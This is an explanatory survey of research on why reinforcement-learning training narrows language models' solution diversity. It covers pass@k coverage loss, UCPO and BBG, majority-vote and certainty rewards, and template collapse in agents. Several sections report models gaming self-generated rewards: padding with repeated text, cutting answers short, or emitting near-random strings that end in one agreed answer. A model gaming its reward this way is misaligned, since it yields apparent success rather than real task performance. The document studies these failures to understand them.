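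Different training settings did not remove the crossover either. Drawing 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 improved pass@128, but that run stopped after 220 steps, before it had converged. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. That drop is surprising because the penalty should help preserve the reference model's variety. One possible reason is that, as Shah and colleagues found, common implementations do not follow the gradient of the intended penalty.

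### Two problems with opposite changes

Suppose a test contains two problems, which a model solves with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02. Training changes these to 0.9 and 0.001. For a success probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the table shows its average over both problems.

| Attempts $k$ | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
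| 64 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

With a single attempt, the gain on the first problem outweighs the loss on the second, so the average rises. With 256 attempts, both policies are practically certain to solve the first problem, so the change in the average comes from the second, where pass@256 has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23.

If a model solves a problem with probability 0.02, all eight rollouts in a group fail 85% of the time, and the problem then has no influence on GRPO's update. Easier problems still change the shared parameters, and nothing in the update prevents this from making the rare solution less likely.

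Pass@k does not measure how many methods a policy uses on a problem, so using fewer correct methods on one problem can lower coverage only by affecting other problems. Suppose one problem can be solved with either algebra or a counting argument, and another only with counting. If training makes the policy use algebra on the first problem, accuracy there does not fall. But if the preference for algebra carries over and reduces the chance of trying counting on the second problem from 5% to 0.1%, pass@256 on that problem drops from nearly 100% to 23%, even if counting always works there.

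### A reward that is indifferent among correct answers

A reward of 0 or 1 gives a policy no incentive to keep more than one correct answer, as in the four-answer example. Dymetman points out that infinitely many policies are optimal, from one that always gives the same correct answer to one that gives every correct answer equally often.

A KL penalty with a small coefficient $\beta$ breaks the tie in favour of the reference model restricted to correct answers. But a real policy may be unable to reach that optimum, and the objective then has to choose between imperfect alternatives. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with accuracies $\mu$ and $\mu'$,

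$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=(\mu'-\mu)-\beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

Dymetman gives an example with three correct and two wrong outputs. One policy is 93% accurate and keeps the correct outputs in their original proportions. Another is 98% accurate but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Their divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the narrower policy's five extra points of accuracy give it a higher score on the objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064.

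In Dymetman's experiments, a toy model collapsed when the penalty was weak, even though it could represent the ideal distribution. Gradient ascent raised accuracy so steeply at the start that the policy narrowed before it could approach the ideal. Starting from a solution found under a stronger penalty greatly reduced the collapse.

Random sampling can also lead the policy to favour one correct method over another. Suppose two correct methods are equally likely and a batch contains eight correct rollouts. The chance of an uneven split is 73%, and the update then favours whichever method appeared more often. The next batch is sampled from a policy that already favours that method. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) demonstrated this in a small simulation with three correct outputs. All three began with equal probability, but GRPO collapsed onto one of them at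 random. Rare methods are at a further disadvantage because most batches don't include them. A method with a probability of 1% appears in only 8% of batches of eight rollouts, and in the others it tends to lose probability as the sampled correct methods gain.

If the methods start with unequal probabilities, the likelier one pulls ahead even without sampling noise. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives this for a policy with a separate logit for each outcome. Under exact gradient ascent on expected reward,

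$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_iA_i-p_jA_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $A_i$ its advantage. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and all other answers are wrong, both have an advantage of 0.6. The log-odds between them then grow at a rate of 0.12. At probabilities of 0.72 and 0.24, the policy is 96% accurate, both advantages are 0.04 and the rate is only 0.02. Most of the concentration therefore happens while the policy still makes many mistakes, though in this model the drift never reverses.

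### Continued training on solved problems

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the fall in coverage. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) trains a model against an exact checker, and they argue that most of its updates go to problems the model can already solve within 256 attempts (pass@256).

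The derivative of pass@k with respect to a problem's success probability $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. At $k=256$, it equals 256 when $p=0$ and about $4\times10^{-13}$ when $p=1/8$. A single success in eight rollouts suggests a success probability of 1/8, which would put pass@256 within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. Further updates on that problem can raise first-try accuracy but can barely improve coverage, and they still concentrate probability on the solutions that the policy happens to sample.

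One success in eight rollouts is only a rough guide to pass@256. A problem with a success probability of 0.001 will occasionally produce one, and its pass@256 is only 23%. But if every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the expected pass@256 after one success in eight is still 99.9%. The opposite error, assuming that a problem with no successes has a low pass@256, is much more common. A problem with a pass@256 of 99% has an 87% chance of producing no success in eight rollouts, so the model can already solve many problems that look unsolved if it is given more attempts.

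Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Problems that the model solved in at least seven of the eight rollouts grew from 16% of the training weight to 64%. After epoch 5, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while validation accuracy stayed at around 72%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only slightly, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

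The timing matches that in Yue and colleagues' run, but Chen and colleagues dispute what the decline means. A net loss of coverage can hide newly solved problems. On 976 held-out problems, the base model solved 711 at least once in 256 attempts and failed on the other 265. After 20 epochs, the trained model solved 38 of those 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

Some of these changes are noise. If a problem's success probability has not changed, a single correct answer across the two sets of 256 attempts is equally likely to be in either set, but five correct answers have only a 3% chance of all being in the later one. Only 3 of the 38 gains involved five or more correct answers, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. Pure noise would also produce about as many gains as losses. There is therefore strong evidence that training lost solutions, but only a few problems provide evidence that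 it found new ones.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested which updates reduce many-try coverage by training separate models, each only on problems with zero, one, four or eight successes in the current eight rollouts. Training only on problems with no observed success raised pass@256 above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes led to progressively larger declines.

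This result fits their account but has another possible explanation. A group of eight failures provides no training signal in standard GRPO, so the researchers used a reward of −1 for each wrong answer. Training on the zero-success group therefore only made sampled wrong answers less likely, while training on the eight-success group only made sampled correct answers more likely. Jin and colleagues found that negative updates raise entropy and positive ones lower it. The experiment changed both the difficulty of the problems and the direction of the updates, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

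Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). It weights each problem by how much raising its success probability is expected to improve pass@16, given how many of its eight rollouts succeeded. When the weights for each possible success count are added up, zero successes accounts for about 67% of the total, one success for 23%, and four or more for none. BBG builds on W-RF, which gives correct rollouts 0.3 times the weight of wrong ones. The table compares BBG with W-RF and two simpler changes to W-RF.

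| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | Minerva, pass@1 | Minerva, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| W-RF, skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| BBG | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

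BBG kept most of the gain in first-try accuracy and ended with about the same coverage as the base model on these benchmarks. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53% to 63%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. Stopping training early recovered much of the lost coverage without any new method. Chen and colleagues ran each method once, on one training set and at one model size, so small differences between the methods may not be reliable.

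### Rewarding correct answers evenly

Lochab and colleagues instead change how training treats the correct answers to each problem. Let $Z$ be the probability that the policy answers correctly, $q$ its distribution among the correct answers, and $u$ the uniform distribution over them. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

$$\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q),$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. For any positive $\tau$, the only optimum is a policy that is always correct and gives every correct answer the same probability.

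The argument for spreading probability evenly over correct answers is that it protects against changes in conditions. Suppose a problem has $m$ correct answers and a change makes up to $s$ of them fail. A uniform policy keeps at least $1-s/m$ of its probability on answers that still work, and no other policy can guarantee as much. The algebra-and-counting example is such a case, because a method that works on one problem fails on the next.

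In practice, UCPO redistributes the credit that GRPO divides equally among the $n$ correct rollouts. Rollout $i$ receives a share of

$$w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/q_i}{\sum_j 1/q_j},$$

where $q_i$ is its probability relative to the other correct rollouts. If three correct rollouts have relative probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, GRPO gives each a third of the credit. With $\tau=0.5$, UCPO gives them 22%, 28% and 50%.

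Lochab and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on three models. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | UCPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | UCPO, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

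Coverage was higher with UCPO on every model, though first-try accuracy was two points lower on the smallest. UCPO's correct solutions also shared fewer equations, with an average diversity score of 0.215 compared with 0.182 for GRPO. Adding a general entropy term to the objective lowered that score to 0.154, so more randomness did not produce more varied correct solutions.

The main comparison includes only trained models, so it shows that UCPO has better coverage than GRPO but not whether UCPO preserves the base model's coverage. Spreading uniformly is also not the only way to get a similar result. On the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, adding an entropy-based bonus to the advantages gave a pass@64 of 83.1%, almost the same as UCPO's, with slightly lower first-try accuracy.

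The method also treats each wording as a separate answer. Long solutions usually have much lower total probability than short ones, because each extra token multiplies the total by a factor below one. Unless the implementation adjusts for length, a gap of 10 nats in log-probability between two correct rollouts would give nearly all the credit controlled by $\tau$ to the less likely rollout, which will often be the longer one. The method could therefore encourage longer solutions while correcting for lost diversity.

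### Whether lost coverage is over-optimisation

The policy earns a higher reward in these runs by giving more correct final answers, not by fooling the checker. But part of the early gain may have little to do with mathematics. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores improved on every benchmark. They attribute some of the benefit of short training runs to learning the expected answer format.

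Whether the runs are over-optimised depends on how the model will be used. If a user will see only one answer, held-out pass@1 is a reasonable true score. In Chen and colleagues' run it levelled off after epoch 5, so the later training was wasteful but not harmful. If developers plan to sample many programs and keep one that passes the tests, coverage is closer to the true score. By that standard, the same run was over-optimised between epochs 5 and 20, even without gaming, because success on the training problems rose while pass@256 on two difficult benchmarks fell.

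Pass@256 can be a poor true score too. It gives full credit for one correct answer among 255 wrong ones, even though such a set is useless to someone who cannot tell which answer is correct. A sensible $k$ is the number of attempts developers can realistically generate and check. In the two-problem example, the trained policy is better for up to three attempts and worse from four onwards.

Coverage also matters for further training, because GRPO cannot learn from a problem that the policy never solves. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that the loss of variety eventually damages first-try accuracy as well. They trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two of its variants, and two versions with a divergence penalty. With all five recipes, accuracy on AIME 2026 dropped abruptly after a period of apparent success.

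Huang and colleagues explain the drop with a theory of strategies, which they define as groups of solutions that an update strengthens or weakens together. They prove, under assumptions about step size and solution length, that training concentrates probability on one strategy per problem. They also prove that useful accuracy across many problems requires a minimum number of strategies. If both results hold, accuracy must eventually fail. But a policy with one dependable method for each problem would not need alternatives, so concentration does harm only when the policy uses a strategy on problems where it does not work. Unstable optimisation can also make accuracy drop. Held-out pass@1 was still rising when Yue and colleagues' run ended at 450 steps, long after its coverage had begun to fall.

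## Models trained on their own confidence or majority vote

An exact checker needs a known answer or a set of tests for every problem, and these are difficult to obtain for hard problems. Some researchers therefore compute the reward from the model's own outputs, treating agreement between rollouts, or the model's confidence in a rollout, as a sign that the answer is correct. These rewards directly favour less varied outputs, whereas an exact checker gives the same reward to correct answers whether they are varied or identical.

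*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for confidence rewards. The starting model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems in question.

### Rewards that need no answer key

The majority-vote reward takes the most common final answer among $N$ rollouts of a prompt as the label. Each rollout then earns

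$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ ends in the most common answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which can train a model on the very problems it has to answer.

Certainty rewards use the policy's probabilities instead. In the table, $T$ is the number of tokens in the rollout, $p_t$ is the policy's distribution over token $t$, $H$ is entropy and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

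| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ |
| Trajectory entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)$ |

A distribution with higher entropy can also have higher self-certainty, because self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally and so depends heavily on how improbable the unlikely tokens are. In a vocabulary of four tokens, for example, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17 nats and a self-certainty of 2.08, while probabilities of 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001 have an entropy of 0.71 nats and a self-certainty of 2.42. A policy can therefore earn this reward while still splitting its probability almost evenly between two tokens.

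The formulas also treat length differently. Suppose a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.30 per token. One variant adds 100 tokens of repeated text, which is easy to predict and so averages −0.01 per token. Another variant reaches the same final answer in 20 tokens.

| Answer | Tokens | Average log-probability | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | −0.30 | $9\times10^{-14}$ |
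| With repeated text | 200 | −0.155 | $3\times10^{-14}$ |
| Short | 20 | −0.30 | 0.0025 |

Sequence probability strongly favours the short response, while the per-token average favours the padded one. A majority vote rewards all three equally because they reach the same final answer.

### How voting reinforces the initial majority

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own majority vote. Their starting point is the optimum of the penalised objective, which multiplies each output's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Let $p_k$ be the total probability of rollouts that end in the majority answer after $k$ updates. If each update reached the optimum, with the current policy as its reference, then

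$$p_{k+1}=\frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p_k}.$$

Every update thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, which gives

$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=e^{k/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

At $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three updates. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong majority grows just as fast as a correct one.

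Real updates move only part of the way to the optimum, so the proof assumes that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance. Without this assumption, $p_k$ could rise with every update but still level off below 1. The proof also assumes that the majority answer never changes.

The derivation also makes two less obvious assumptions. The first is that the reference model is updated along with the policy, whereas an ordinary KL penalty keeps the original model as the reference. With a fixed reference, the odds could grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ only once. This limit matters little under a weak penalty, because at $\beta=0.005$ the factor is already $e^{200}$. The second is that each problem can be treated separately, although a real model uses the same parameters for all of them.

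In the limit, the policy becomes the original model restricted to rollouts that end in its initial majority answer. Dymetman derived the same result for an exact checker, with the correct answers in place of the majority answer. Solutions that lead to the majority answer keep their relative odds, so in theory answer entropy falls to zero but some variety of method remains.

He and colleagues tested the derivation by training on four MATH-500 problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per update. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% after 50 steps. Their ordinary runs used only eight rollouts per vote, which makes the votes much noisier. If two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less likely one wins outright in 26% of such votes and ties in another 26%.

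*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a stable majority. It models training on one problem as a continuous flow and rewards each answer by the probability that another sample agrees with it. A separate term pulls the policy towards giving all $n$ answers equal probability. If the coefficient of that term is below $1/n$, almost every starting policy ends up committed to the answer that was most probable at the start. Raising the sampling temperature changes only how fast this happens.

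A bonus for rare answers can prevent the collapse if it is large enough. Suppose that seven of eight rollouts agree, that each of these seven receives a reward of 1 for matching the majority, and that every rollout also receives a bonus of $-c\log(\text{share of its answer})$. The rollout that differs receives $c\log 8$ in total, and each of the others receives $1+c\log(8/7)$. The rare answer receives more only if $c\log 7>1$, so $c$ must exceed 0.514.

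Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 128 problems chosen so that half the initial majorities were wrong. Without the bonus, a single answer came to dominate on 66% to 79% of the problems they counted. With $c=0.6$, this happened on at most 2%. Pass@32 was 71% with the bonus and 56% without it, but pass@1 was lower with the bonus, at 36.5% compared with 48.1%. The bonus treats all answers alike, so it can keep a correct minority answer among the samples, but in their model it cannot make that answer overtake a wrong majority.

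### A vote reward that rises while accuracy falls

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards from majority votes and once with rewards from the correct answers. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. They tested the models on two years of AIME problems and on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

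At first, the model trained on majority votes matched or exceeded the one trained on correct answers. Later, its accuracy on the test benchmarks fell while the vote reward kept rising, which is over-optimisation. Its policy entropy also fell faster than that of the model trained on correct answers.

Reward accuracy, the share of rollouts whose vote reward matches the reward a correct label would have given, also fell. This measure can fall without any loss of correct answers, so the decline on the test benchmarks is better evidence of harm. For example, if three of eight rollouts share one wrong answer and the other five give five different wrong answers, the vote wrongly rewards three rollouts and rightly rejects five, so its accuracy is 62.5%. If all eight later give the same wrong answer, its accuracy falls to zero, although the number of correct answers hasn't changed.

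Tuning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The run with 32 rollouts per prompt collapsed within 180 steps and the run with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for the whole epoch (one pass through the data). More rollouts make the vote more reliable, but they also reinforce the majority answer more consistently. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. With all the helpful settings combined, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four epochs.

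*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar course for a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same kind of data. The model's accuracy on held-out problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then deteriorated, while the vote reward and the divergence from the starting model jumped. The collapsed model responded to nearly any prompt with an almost random string of tokens followed by the same final answer. Token entropy was very high in these outputs despite the identical answers, so a check for low token entropy would have missed the collapse.

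The one-problem derivation does not predict this outcome. If every problem settled on its initial majority answer, accuracy would approach the starting model's majority-vote accuracy and stay there. Training can favour giving the same answer to every problem because all prompts share the same parameters. That answer wins every vote, and Shafayat and colleagues point out that it may be easier to learn than the task.

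Shared parameters can also help. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without their answers, its average accuracy on those problems reached 68.1%, compared with 50.8% for the starting model's majority vote over 1,024 samples. Some initially wrong majorities must therefore have changed, contrary to the assumption in the proof.

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on training sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. After training on 32 problems, the policy had diverged from the starting model by 0.057 nats, about half as much as with 512 problems. He et al. suggest that a small set lets the model memorise its answers without changing its general behaviour.

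In an extreme version, they chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps every label was wrong and the rollouts almost fully agreed, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC problems improved. So a policy can improve on other problems while losing nearly all variety in its answers to the training problems and getting them all wrong. At most two labels were correct at any step, and only at a few early steps, so the improvement may have the same unexplained source as the gains under random rewards.

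Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems during vote training in three models. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. Most of the gain came from problems the models could already solve. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost accuracy on more than half the problems, although its average accuracy held steady or rose slightly.

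On the problems this Llama model ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none by the final third. Selecting these problems by their outcome guarantees some decline, but the size of the drop shows that the model could easily answer many of them correctly early on. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities are much more common on harder problems. Voting is therefore least reliable where correct labels are hardest to obtain.

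### Short answers and repetitive padding

He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of the four certainty rewards, after tuning the settings separately for each. The models largely failed in the ways the reward formulas favour.

| Reward | How the run failed |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Answers became too short |
| Token entropy | Repeated text lowered the average entropy |
| Trajectory entropy | Repeated text raised the average log-probability |
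| Self-certainty | Gradual decline |
| Majority vote | Gradual decline |

Multiplying token probabilities lowers the reward with almost every extra token, while averaging lets easy tokens dilute the effect of difficult ones. Majority voting has neither bias because it scores only the final answer. He et al. attribute the slower decline under self-certainty to a weaker push towards a single token, which is consistent with the four-token example above.

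*Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) penalised the total entropy of all tokens instead of the average, so each additional uncertain token reduced the policy's reward. The paper compared this with a plain length penalty, $-T/T_{\max}$, where $T$ is the output length and $T_{\max}$ is its maximum. Both penalties shortened answers in all four models trained, and both temporarily raised accuracy before collapse.

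Much of that gain came from answers that finished before the limit of 4,096 tokens. Qwen3-8B initially hit the limit on 98% of its attempts at AIME 2024 and scored 1.3%. At its best under the length penalty, it hit the limit on 47% and scored 42.9%. With summed entropy, the corresponding figures were 59% and 34.2%. The length penalty doesn't measure reasoning, so its larger gain can't have come from selecting better solutions. Accuracy still rose temporarily when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the length rewards between rollouts, so some improvement was possible even without a link between length and reward.

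Shortening can be useful at first and then turn into collapse. In a run with the length penalty and a limit of 16,000 tokens, the mean length for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 11,310 to 8,015 tokens in 65 steps, while accuracy stayed at about 25%. By step 90, the mean length was 954 tokens and accuracy was 8%. By step 125, both were zero.

### Opposite length failures in code generation

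In code generation, the same reward can lead to either failure. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems with several certainty rewards. They measured its accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of 279 recent programming problems, and limited outputs to 8,192 tokens. The table shows the runs with the token-entropy reward, which used 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty except where stated.

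| Setting | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 rollouts | 16.6% | 13.9% | about 8,100 |
| 12 rollouts | 15.4% | 12.9% | under 1,400 |
| 8 rollouts | 14.9% | 13.1% | under 1,400 |
| KL coefficient of 0.005 | 16.0% | 12.7% | about 1,040 |
| Three passes over each batch | 15.8% | 8.3% | about 8,170 |

In the first run, accuracy peaked around step 30 and then declined as outputs grew from about 7,300 tokens almost to the length limit. With a KL penalty, outputs shrank to short answers instead, and final accuracy was no better. This may be because long stretches of repetition are improbable under the reference model, so the penalty discourages padding more than it discourages short, overconfident answers.

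The penalty seemed to help slightly with two other rewards. For trajectory entropy, final accuracy was 14.2% with the penalty and 13.9% without it. For probability disparity, which rewards a large gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, it was 14.1% with the penalty and 13.3% without it. But with 279 problems and four attempts at each, the standard error of each score is between one and two percentage points, so these differences may be noise.

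The paper's account of the default runs is not fully consistent. In its main results, all the certainty rewards shorten outputs to between 731 and 1,049 tokens by step 100, but in its detailed comparison, three of the same default runs end near the length limit after 150 steps or more. These results could both be correct if outputs shrank and then grew, but Jin and colleagues do not report such a reversal. Whether these runs collapsed into short or long outputs is therefore less certain than the decline in accuracy.

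### Entropy and length under rewards for certainty

With the token-entropy reward, the average reward is the negative of the policy's average entropy. Falling entropy therefore shows only that the optimiser is increasing the reward, whether accuracy is rising, as it did up to step 30 in the first coding run, or falling, as it did afterwards. The other certainty rewards don't match entropy exactly, but they also favour concentrated distributions. With majority voting, a fall in answer entropy is likewise nearly equivalent to a rise in reward.

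Models trained on these rewards can also perform well when their entropy is low. When Jin and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-4B, entropy again fell towards zero under every certainty reward and stayed high with GRPO and real tests. Yet on LiveCodeBench v5, the model trained on self-certainty scored 41.5% and the one trained on token entropy scored 37.3%, compared with 34.6% for GRPO. On a later version of the benchmark, the self-certainty and GRPO models scored about the same. The comparison covers only 105 steps, so a later collapse remains possible.

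High starting entropy did not prevent collapse. He et al. compared two base models with versions that had also been trained on worked examples. Both base models started with higher entropy but collapsed sooner when trained on their own majority vote.

A more informative sign is whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. Jin and colleagues measured this in their smaller model after 105 steps. Training on self-certainty had made the model more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, so the confidence scores of the two groups overlapped more than they did after GRPO. However, this comparison requires some problems with known answers or tests, which can also be used to measure accuracy directly.

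The token-entropy formula does not include length, so a change in length is evidence of how the policy is raising its reward. Growth towards the length limit with repeated text suggests padding. Shortening suggests that the policy is leaving out uncertain steps. In the code runs that shortened, words associated with reasoning became much rarer, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* similarly links entropy minimisation to missing transition words. Shortening is less informative under sequence probability or a direct length penalty, because these rewards favour shorter outputs by design.

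Whether outputs get longer or shorter does not show how much damage the training has done. Outputs also shortened under GRPO with real tests. With three passes over each batch, they fell to about 3,600 tokens while accuracy reached 17.7%, higher than in any of the smaller model's token-entropy runs. Two of the token-entropy runs ended near the length limit, one with 13.9% accuracy and the other with 8.3%.

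## Two failures that entropy and length can miss

Many of the runs above show that falling entropy or growing length can be a false alarm. Training can also go wrong without a distinctive change in either. An agent's reasoning can lose its connection with the situation while remaining varied, and a policy can learn to exploit a loophole while writing explanations of ordinary length.

### Reasoning that ignores the input

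In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models as agents that act over several turns. At each turn, the agent reads an observation, writes out its reasoning and chooses an action. During training, the reasoning often drifted towards boilerplate that would fit any observation, a failure the researchers call template collapse. An agent with plenty of varied boilerplate can still write something different each time it sees the same observation, so its entropy need not fall.

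Let $X$ be everything in the agent's context before it reasons at a given turn, and let $Z$ be the reasoning, without the action. The total variety of the reasoning then has two parts:

$$H(Z) = H(Z\mid X) + I(X;Z).$$

Ordinary entropy measures track the conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$, which is the entropy of the reasoning given the input, averaged over inputs. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the reasoning. It is zero when the reasoning has the same distribution for every input.

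Suppose four inputs are equally likely. At first the agent has two suitable plans for each input and chooses between them at random, and no two inputs share a plan. Later it uses one of two stock templates half the time, and in the end it always uses one of them. The last column shows how often an observer could identify the input from the reasoning alone, breaking ties at random.

| Reasoning | $H(Z\mid X)$ (nats) | $I(X;Z)$ (nats) | $H(Z)$ (nats) | Input identified |
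|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own plans only | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 100% |
| Own plans or templates | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 62.5% |
| Templates only | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 25% |

Entropy within an input doubles by the halfway point, so someone watching only that statistic might think the agent was exploring more. By the end, it has returned to its starting value, although the final reasoning is unrelated to the input.

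### Measuring dependence on the input

To estimate the mutual information during training, Wang, Gui and colleagues compute how probable each piece of reasoning is under its own prompt and under every other prompt in the batch. For reasoning $z_i$ from prompt $x_i$, in a batch of $P$ prompts, the estimate averages

$$\log\pi(z_i\mid x_i)-\log\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\pi(z_i\mid x_j).$$

In the first row of the table, each plan has a probability of 1/2 under its own prompt and an average probability of 1/8 over all four prompts, which gives $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats. Retrieval accuracy, a simpler measure that corresponds to the table's last column, is the share of reasoning texts that are most probable under their own prompt. Neither measure needs another model or new rollouts.

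The estimate cannot exceed $\log P$, where $P$ is the number of prompts in the batch, because the average always includes the text's own prompt. The researchers normally used eight prompts per batch, which gives a maximum of 2.08 nats. Several versions of the estimate also divide by the number of tokens, which lowers the maximum to 0.010 nats per token for a 200-token text and 0.021 for a 100-token text. Reasoning could therefore score higher just by getting shorter. Retrieval accuracy avoids this problem because it compares the same text under different prompts.

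The experiments covered seven tasks. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. In FrozenLake, it crosses a grid where it sometimes slips. The others were mathematics questions with several attempts, the Countdown number puzzle, web search, online shopping and programming. Most runs trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 updates.

Without any countermeasure, retrieval accuracy fell early in training, before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high or spiked. Across runs with different strengths of entropy bonus, KL penalty and prompt filtering, the best mutual-information measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.39 with task success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy went with slightly worse performance.

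A correlation of 0.39 is only moderate, and *RAGEN-2* contains exceptions. In one set of Sokoban runs, the most successful setting solved 45% of puzzles with a retrieval accuracy of 36%. The unfiltered run had a higher retrieval accuracy, 54%, but solved only 17%. Another run had a retrieval accuracy of 91% and solved 16%. Reasoning can depend on the input and still be wrong, so high mutual information is at most a necessary condition for good reasoning.

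Reasoning also became shorter in all eight runs for which the researchers plotted its length, including some on other groups' tasks, so watching for length growth would have given no warning. The researchers regard this shortening as a mark of template collapse. But one of the eight runs used their own remedy, so shortening does not separate collapsed runs from healthier ones.

### A weak reward signal as the proposed cause

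Wang, Gui and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts whose rollouts all earn nearly the same reward. They prove that the part of the gradient that comes from reward satisfies

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\rVert^2},$$

where $R$ is the reward. When the reward hardly varies, this part is small, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still change the policy. Measured gradients fitted this account. The reward part grew with the variance of reward, while the part from the two regularising terms was about the same for all prompts. (The bound assumes that training does not divide advantages by the spread of rewards. Standard GRPO does, and the paper argues that this amplifies noise on low-variance prompts.)

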